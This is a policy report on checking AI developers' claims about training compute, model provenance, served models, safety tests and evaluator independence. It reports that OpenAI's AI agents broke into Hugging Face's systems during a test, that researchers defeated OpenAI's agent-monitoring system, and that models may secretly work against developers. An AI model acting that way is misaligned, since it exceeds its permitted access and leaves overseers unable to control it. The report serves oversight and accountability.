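Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The laboratory's run would pass $10^{25}$ operations on its 17th day.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which covers more than the main training run. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

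| Developers must count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming, where testers try to make the model misbehave |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier models whose weights they merged or started from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach this one |
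| Anything else that directly updated the parameters | Reward models, exploratory research, failed synthetic-data experiments and recomputation |

Generating synthetic data can add a lot of compute. Suppose the laboratory generated ten trillion tokens with an existing model that has 200 billion active parameters, then kept the best trillion for training. Generating text requires only forward passes, so this would take about $2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The laboratory must count the operations for all ten trillion tokens, which raises its total to $2.2 \times 10^{25}$.

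The exception for parent models, by contrast, can keep the declared total low even when the developer used a lot of computing power. A developer could use an enormous amount of compute to train a parent, use the parent to teach a small model, and correctly declare a modest total for the small one.

The Commission accepts any method that should be accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, if the developer documents its assumptions. An honest developer that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$, below the threshold, may have used as much as $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a developer lied about a figure in that range.

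There is no official standard yet for calculating training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex model designs and the need for standardised methods. But the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

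The threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

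### Who supplies the figure

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer supplies the supporting information and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model without being notified, but only if it learns of the model some other way.

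A developer must also keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the computing resources used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. These figures are more useful than a single total because an investigator can check them against one another. For example, a developer that declared 20,000 chips running for 30 days but only enough energy for 5,000 would need to explain the discrepancy.

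The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs from the developer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or with deeper access that can include source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and under the Commission's guidelines the limit is whichever is higher. A developer risks a fine for giving an incorrect or misleading answer or for not answering.

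Even with these powers, the Commission depends on the developer it is checking for information. Article 91 lets it request information from the developer, but not from the cloud company that rented out the chips or the utility that supplied the power. With access to the model, the Commission could learn the number of parameters, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to Monday 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives Saturday 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office.

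According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. None of these accounts lists training compute as a subject. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The Office must therefore already have had a list of such developers, presumably based largely on their own notifications.

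The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could be misleading. A simple request creates no duty to reply for certain AI systems, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer.

According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision. Mondaq lists no such powers for investigating the models themselves, so it is unclear whether an inspector could use them to examine a training cluster's records.

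American laws have so far required less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. Covered developers must publish certain safety information and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require developers to report their compute totals, and each determines for itself whether it is covered. To outsiders, a developer that mistakenly calculates a total below the threshold looks the same as one that is actually below it. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

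The laboratory's run would meet the training-compute threshold in the EU but not in California or New York. At the same speed, its cluster would need about 165 days to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report large training runs to the Commerce Department. It went further by also requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations a second, about 100,000 of the laboratory's chips. A regulator could have compared what a company said it had trained with what its machines could do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

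| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Who works out the total | What the authority can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | $10^{25}$ | The developer, which notifies the Commission | Documents, further information and access to the model |
| **California SB 53** | $10^{26}$ | The developer, which does not have to file it | Published safety documents and incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |
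| **New York RAISE Act** | $10^{26}$ | The developer | Similar documents and reports, with a state office to oversee them |
| **US Executive Order 14110 (revoked)** | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The developer, which reported it to the Commerce Department | Reports on training, security and test results, and on large clusters |

### Records that somebody else holds

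All of these totals are self-reported. Other companies hold records that could support or contradict them, listed here by how much weight a regulator could put on each today:

| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals | What happens if the developer owns its data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Cloud bills** | The cloud company | Type of chip, number and hours rented | No bill exists. |
| **2. Chip sales** | The chip maker and its distributors | How many chips the developer could have | The record still exists, but it doesn't show how the developer used the chips. |
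| **3. Power and network measurements** | The utility holds the site's power records; the data centre's operator usually holds the rest | How busy the site was, and perhaps what kind of work it did | The developer controls every instrument inside the building. |
| **4. Usage counts signed by chips** | The chips, or whoever collects their reports | Operations or hours for each chip | The developer can try to tamper with the chips or leave some of them out. |

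A cloud bill ranks first as evidence because the company that issued it saw the chips in use and had a financial reason to charge for every hour. For the laboratory's run, the bill would show 14.4 million chip-hours. The regulator would still have to estimate utilisation, but it would no longer have to rely on the laboratory's figures for $N$ or $L$. However, a developer may rent from several companies, so one bill gives only a minimum number of chip-hours.

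The regulator should ask the cloud company directly for the bill, for the same reason an auditor writes to a company's bank. It should also consider the cloud company's possible conflicts of interest, since several large cloud companies have invested in the laboratories that rent from them, and Google is both a cloud company and an AI developer.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. These reports would have been third-party evidence based on the cloud companies' own records. The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

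Chip sales are the best record of training compute for a laboratory that owns its cluster. They set an upper limit on the compute the cluster could have supplied, and the laboratory can't alter the seller's books. But chips often pass through server makers and resellers, and a buyer can lease chips from someone else or move them abroad. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, holds the sales record itself, so the regulator would have to ask the factory that made the chips.

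A power bill can show whether a run was short or long. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster draws 28 megawatts and uses about 20 gigawatt-hours over 30 days or 60 over 90 days. The bill wouldn't show whether the chips spent the extra 60 days training a second model or answering customers' questions. It would also omit any power the site generates itself.

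Network traffic is a better indicator of the kind of work chips are doing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer questions can work in small groups that send out little besides text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. The regulator and the developer would both have to inspect the devices, which would sit inside the developer's building.

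Signed usage counts could eventually be the most precise of the four. Each chip would keep a running total of its operations or busy hours and sign it on request, together with a fresh random number. If the signing keys resisted tampering, the developer could not change the figures even if it owned the building. No regulator can rely on such counts yet. Even when they exist, a sum of counts from 19,000 chips will not include another thousand that never report, so the regulator will still need the sales records. The counts would also include recomputation, which the declared total leaves out.

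### Accounting for the rest of the time

A correct compute total for one training run does not show whether the laboratory carried out another. Checking a negative claim, such as "We trained no other large model this quarter", requires a record of everything the cluster could have been doing.

Compute accounting treats a cluster's time as a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that records what its chips do, lets a verifier check the record, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain to violate an agreement.

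Suppose the laboratory ran its 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. The declared training run took 30 days, or 600,000 chip-days. The laboratory needs to explain the other 60 days, which is enough time for two more runs of the same size.

Write $T$ for the length of the period in days and $v_i$ for the chip-days of each use that the regulator has verified. The unexplained time is

$$R = NT - \sum_i v_i,$$

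and the largest training run that could be hidden in it is

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = R \times 86{,}400 \times H \times U_{\max}.$$

The factor 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. $U_{\max}$ should be the highest utilisation anybody could achieve, since a laboratory with something to hide would run its chips efficiently.

If the laboratory attributes 40 of the missing days to serving customers, 12 to experiments and 5 to repairs, three days of cluster time remain unexplained. At 50% utilisation, the cluster could perform $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations in that time, well below the European threshold. This supports the laboratory's negative claim, provided that the regulator can verify how the other 87 days were used.

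To rule out a hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations, the regulator must reduce the unexplained time to about 231,000 chip-days, or 13% of the total. For California's threshold of $10^{26}$, the chip count is enough without any explanation of how the chips were used, because this cluster couldn't perform that many operations in 90 days even at 50% utilisation. This assumes that the laboratory neither started from an earlier run's weights nor used chips elsewhere.

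Verifying the declared uses is the difficult part. Re-running a sample of the work would expose the laboratory's code, data and weights, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They call this "a tall order". It may be easier for a domestic regulator dealing with one company, since both are subject to the same courts.

A laboratory could also overstate how long its declared run took. If the run took 21 days at 50% utilisation, the laboratory could report 30 days at 35% and use the spare nine days for a secret run of $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Re-running a sample of the training steps would confirm the calculations but not how fast the original cluster did them. To detect the overstatement, the regulator needs a good estimate of the highest speed possible on that hardware. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved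 research problems.

Chip time that the laboratory attributes to customers raises a similar problem, because the same chips can serve customers in the day and train at night. Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry the text of answers but not the updates that a large training run has to exchange. The regulator could then treat those chips as unavailable for large-scale training without looking at the laboratory's code. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough.

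Accounting for one cluster doesn't cover chips in another. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones. A developer may also split a training run between several sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, since few companies make advanced chips. The accounting also has to continue from one quarter to the next, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later.

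### How ready the methods are

Both teams are hopeful about compute accounting in the long run but don't consider it ready. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they examined still need years of research. Baker and colleagues outline six largely separate kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect developers could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues' paper is a working draft without formal peer review, based on the literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis.

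These judgments assume a harder case than a laboratory reporting to its regulator. Both papers are mainly about agreements between states, where a well-resourced government may be trying to cheat. A company usually has fewer resources, and its government can punish it. Scher and Thiergart suggest further study of less capable adversaries and domestic regulation.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say that this could begin immediately if the owner allowed it. Inspection would determine $N$ without relying on sales records or signed counts.

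Laboratory staff are another source available now. A secret run on 20,000 chips would need engineers, and some of them might report it. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler, so the Commission can now hear about an undeclared run from someone other than the developer.

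The technical methods still need practical trials. In 2025, Baker and colleagues called for pilot programmes, such as voluntary commitments by companies, and for outside teams to attack the designs.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the second processor that Petrie and colleagues want to seal in with each AI chip. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared work, which would help verify the register.

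### Estimates by outsiders

Some researchers estimate training compute without the developer's help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates for many models and rates its confidence in each. It uses the same two methods as developers, so the quality of its estimates depends on what the developer has disclosed.

Training compute is easiest to estimate for open models. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Anyone can multiply these two numbers together, then by six, to get an estimate of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations, though this still relies on Meta's self-reported figures.

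For closed models, outsiders often have neither number. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, and other leading companies now usually withhold the same details. Researchers then estimate training compute from clues such as the size of the developer's clusters, the model's speed and price, and its scores on standard tests. Any outside figure for a closed model released in 2026 is likely to be inferred this way unless the developer has disclosed more than usual.

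Epoch AI's most confident rating allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction. If a model's estimate is $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the true total could be anywhere from $6 \times 10^{24}$ to $5.4 \times 10^{25}$, so the model could be on either side of the European threshold. An estimate this imprecise can't show that a developer misreported its total by half, but it could expose one that had notified nobody about a model apparently trained with $10^{26}$ operations. The Commission could then use Article 91 to ask how the developer had arrived at its own figure.

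## Checking what developers say about a model release

A developer that releases a model usually makes several claims about it, such as that an outside group tested it, that training started from random weights, that the developer's online service runs the same model, and that the model passed its safety tests. Outsiders can check much of this themselves if the developer publishes the weights, but if it offers the model only as a service, they mostly have to work from the model's answers.

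### The tested model and the released model

Developers produce many versions of a model before release, so an outside test score may be for a version the public never gets. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. In a post that Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. People could not download that version.

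After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and suggests that Meta had tuned it to win votes. LMArena then tested the downloadable version. AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

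heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model Meta submitted had "Experimental" in its name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its policies.

An evaluator can guard against such a mix-up by keeping its own record of what it tested:

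1. The evaluator obtains the weights and computes their digest from the copy it is about to test.
2. It runs the tests on that copy.
3. It signs a statement containing the digest, the test settings and the results, and registers the statement in a transparency log.
4. When the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute their digest and compare it with the one in the statement.

A digest of the model's weights, held by the evaluator, serves as a commitment because the developer cannot change it afterwards. The evaluator can publish the digest long before the release, since it reveals nothing useful about the weights. The evaluator must compute the digest itself, because otherwise the developer could hand over one model for testing and the digest of another.

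With open weights, a matching digest shows that the laboratory released the same weights that the evaluator tested, unless somebody has broken the hash function. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a swapped model, a last-minute safety fix and a conversion to another file format all change the digest. The evaluator can then repeat its tests on the published files, as LMArena did, to see how much the change matters. It should also record the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) and the settings for generating text, because either can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same.

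The method requires the evaluator to have the weights. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's server receives only answers, so it cannot hash the weights. Even if the developer lends it the weights, nobody outside can later hash the ones the developer's service has loaded. The developer could publish a digest of those weights, but that statement would be self-issued. Secure hardware that compares digests before the model answers, as in Attestable Audits, could confirm which weights the service has loaded, if users trust the hardware.

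The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the nonprofit METR, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-4 before the model's launch in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the conclusion that reliable judgments about the launched model would need experiments on the final version. An evaluator of a closed model can at least save the answers it receives during testing and compare them with the public service's answers. The comparison must be statistical because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

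### The stated starting point

Many developers take a model that someone else has published and train it further. This is often legal, but users may want to know because the new model can inherit flaws from the old one. It also matters to regulators because the European compute total includes the training of any earlier model whose weights the developer started from.

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

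Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the work came from the base model, but reports differ on what he was measuring. eWeek describes it as a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) as a quarter of the pretraining. If eWeek is right, a developer in the same position that reported only its own training to the European Commission would leave out about a quarter of the total computing power.

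*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that the next version, Composer 2.5, also comes from Kimi K2.5, and lists that model's additional pretraining among the things Cursor has not disclosed.

Users caught the Composer 2 omission through a stray name, which a more careful developer could have removed. A statistical test can instead look for evidence in a model's answers that it was derived from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) bases its test on the observation that further training usually changes only part of a model's behaviour, so a derived model should agree with its parent more often than unrelated models do.

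The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of control models that are known to be unrelated to the suspect. It then counts how often the suspect's output matches that of each other model. In simplified form, let $n$ be the number of prompts, $s_f$ the share on which the suspect agrees with the possible parent, $s_c$ the share on which it agrees with a control, and $\bar{s}$ the average of the two. The tester computes

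$$z = \frac{s_f - s_c}{\sqrt{2\,\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}}.$$

In an invented example, a model agrees with its possible parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 54%, so $z$ is about 3.6. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 6,000 tries. If the figures were 56% and 54%, $z$ would be only 0.9, which is too small to count as evidence. The tester makes this comparison for every control and corrects for the number of comparisons, since each one adds another chance of a lucky result.

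On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the tester's positive results were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. In a wide search, a much larger share of positive results could be wrong. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 models, of which 50 derive from the laboratory's, with a test that finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The search would correctly flag about 42 models and wrongly flag about 100. Because false positives can be this common, a positive result is a good reason to question the developer but a poor basis for a penalty.

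The largest models in those collections had 4 billion parameters, while Composer 2.5 has about a trillion. Longer retraining also weakens the resemblance. Two models can agree for other reasons, such as both being trained on the same documents or one being trained on the other's answers. Good controls reduce this risk, but the investigator has to know which models to choose.

A claim to have started from random weights is even harder to confirm, because the test can compare a model only with possible parent models that the investigator thinks of and can query. If the laboratory had started from an unpublished model, the investigator would have nothing to compare the new model with.

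### What the online service runs

Suppose the hospital pays a cloud company to run the model instead of running it itself. The company could save money by compressing the weights or substituting a smaller model. Because the hospital has the published weights, it can run them on a rented machine for a few hours and compare the answers with the company's.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, a standard question in statistics about whether two sets of observations come from the same source. For the hospital, the test would go as follows:

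1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from the published weights.
2. Send the same prompts to the cloud service, with the same settings, and collect as many answers again.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are.
4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets, and measure again. Repeat this many times to see how large a gap chance would produce.
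5. Conclude that the service differs if the real gap exceeds 95% of the random ones.

The tests that worked best measure the gap with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two answers from the published weights and $y$ and $y'$ two answers from the service. Let $k$ be a score for how similar two texts are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character. Then

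$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. If the service runs the same model, an answer from one set resembles an answer from the other as closely as it resembles its own neighbours, and the three terms cancel. If the service runs something else, answers from different sets resemble each other less and the result is above zero.

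The researchers evaluated their tests on a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions. With about ten answers per prompt, the best test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, counting each model at each provider as a separate service. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights.

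A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 1.6 of 31 faithful services on average, so false alarms could explain one or two of the eleven flagged services, but not plausibly all of them. The test also misses some altered models, so a few of the other 20 may have differed too.

A difference does not show that a provider meant to deceive anyone. Compression is a common way to cut costs, and a provider may disclose it. A different system prompt, a bug in the serving software or an unnoticed change in default settings could also cause a difference. The hospital should ask the provider about these before accusing it of fraud.

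Customers of "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to closed models such as GPT-5, have more reason for suspicion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three of these services, covering eight model configurations, with prompts from two sets of exam questions and two sets of harmful requests. On the mathematics and science questions, one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from those of the official models. A separate fingerprinting tool, which tries to identify a model from its answers, gave broadly consistent results.

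Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-5, so the researchers used OpenAI's service as the reference. This comparison can catch a reseller that serves a different model, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's service runs the model OpenAI tested. Answers that an outside evaluator saved during testing would be a better reference, as long as the evaluator tested the right model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider always serves the model it claims to, because the test covers only the answers collected. A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The hospital can make this harder by writing new prompts that look like its ordinary work and sending them from its usual account at irregular times.

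The provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction $q$ of requests, chosen at random. If $P$ is the real model's distribution of answers and $Q$ the cheaper one's, the hospital receives the mixture $(1-q)P + qQ$, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{mixture}, P) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q, P).$$

The random error in the measurement shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting substitution in a fraction $q$ of requests takes about $1/q^2$ times as many answers as detecting a complete swap. If one request in ten is substituted, the hospital would need about 100 times as many. When $q is small enough, the hospital might find it just as practical to run the model itself.

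### Whether the safety tests happened as described

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a long document about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. They choose the tests, run most of them and decide which results to include. A reader who can spot weak reasoning in the card still cannot see what the developer left out.

An outside reviewer can help readers judge how well a developer's evidence supports its claims. Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as system cards, and in May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of one report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how people used its model, and METR judged that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to establish much about the overall risk. These flaws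 did not show that the conclusion was wrong.

From August to October 2026, METR had much deeper access. It studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Haiku 5.5 system card had reported that Anthropic's models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

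These two numbers are compatible because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, and its error range was 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's public risk report from August. It compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this.

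METR still relied on data that Anthropic had collected and supplied. Unlike the auditor who sees only a spreadsheet, it could ask questions and compare several internal sources, but it would have had trouble noticing a record that Anthropic never showed it. Evaluators can gather their own evidence by attacking a system directly. According to METR's list of its work, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

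Even an outside evaluator can get two different but correct scores for the same model, depending on the test set-up. For example, the laboratory's model might solve 60% of a set of interactive puzzles on the evaluator's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models. It might solve 90% on a second set-up that uses the laboratory's own software for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

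The standard score is better for comparing the model with other companies' models, because all of them run under the same conditions. The higher score may be a better guide to what a customer with the laboratory's software could achieve. A press release that quoted only one score would give a very different impression depending on which one it was.

The software around a model matters more now that models carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted the model as a chatbot user would. A test of an AI agent also has to supply tools, keep a history and decide when the agent has run out of time. A signed test result should therefore identify this software by its digest, along with the model, the questions and the number of attempts.

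The evaluator can also log its test plan before it starts. If the plan lists ten tests and the final report covers seven, readers know to ask about the other three. Readers should still be careful about applying the results to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

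### What makes an auditor independent

An evaluator with no formal tie to a developer can still depend on it. The most familiar reason is payment, as when an auditor hopes for next year's contract. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its risk assessments, although it acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, more than most evaluators could raise.

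A donor-funded evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the model. If the developer might respond to a harsh report by denying access to the next model, the evaluator has some of the same incentives as an auditor worried about losing fees. A contract that guarantees access for several years, or a law that requires it, would protect the evaluator better than the developer's goodwill does.

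Access also determines what an evaluator can find. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They began with two days at OpenAI's offices and ended with six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgment than human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in the subject.)

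An independent evaluator should also make its own measurements where it can, and choose what to measure. The Wirecard case showed that an auditor has to decide whom to ask. If the developer picks the records and the interviewees, the evaluator may describe them accurately and still miss the problem.

Finally, the evaluator needs to be free to publish unfavorable findings. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report could expose customer data or help an attacker. Readers can accept omissions if the evaluator is allowed to say where they are, why the developer insisted on them and how they affect the conclusion.

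### Laws and pledges

Two Californian bills from 2025 took different approaches to auditor independence. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. This would help with bad auditors, but it would not give good ones access to AI laboratories. SB 813, in a 2025 version, would have the attorney general approve private bodies that could certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to invite inspection, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

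Federal policy relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it remained unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with an arrangement that falls short on how evaluators are paid, what they can access and whether their findings are published.

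### Embedded evaluators since September

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier that month. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture fails that test. Its role is also in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says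 that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that one customer may not matter much to it, but the joint business gives it a stake in Anthropic's success.

The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, looks much better. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

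Anthropic gives other outside evaluators fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which follows a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish freely. METR was the only evaluator at the top level. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" on an Anthropic release should check which level the evaluator had.

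METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress came out three weeks later, under an older agreement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

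The second reason deserves some weight, since METR itself was concerned that AI development might be accelerating dangerously. But the effect was that the public, unlike METR, could not form its own view. McCandlish also said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluations, so the report does not show how Anthropic will behave under the October terms. The first embedded report with an unwelcome finding will be better evidence of that.

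OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations with different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and testing whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
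- **Transluce** is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** is analysing models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, though it will also publish what it learns. The others face limits that METR does not face at Anthropic:

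| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they can examine** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and the results |
| **Whom they can interview** | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
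| **What they can publish** | Their findings, without prior approval and with narrow removals | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

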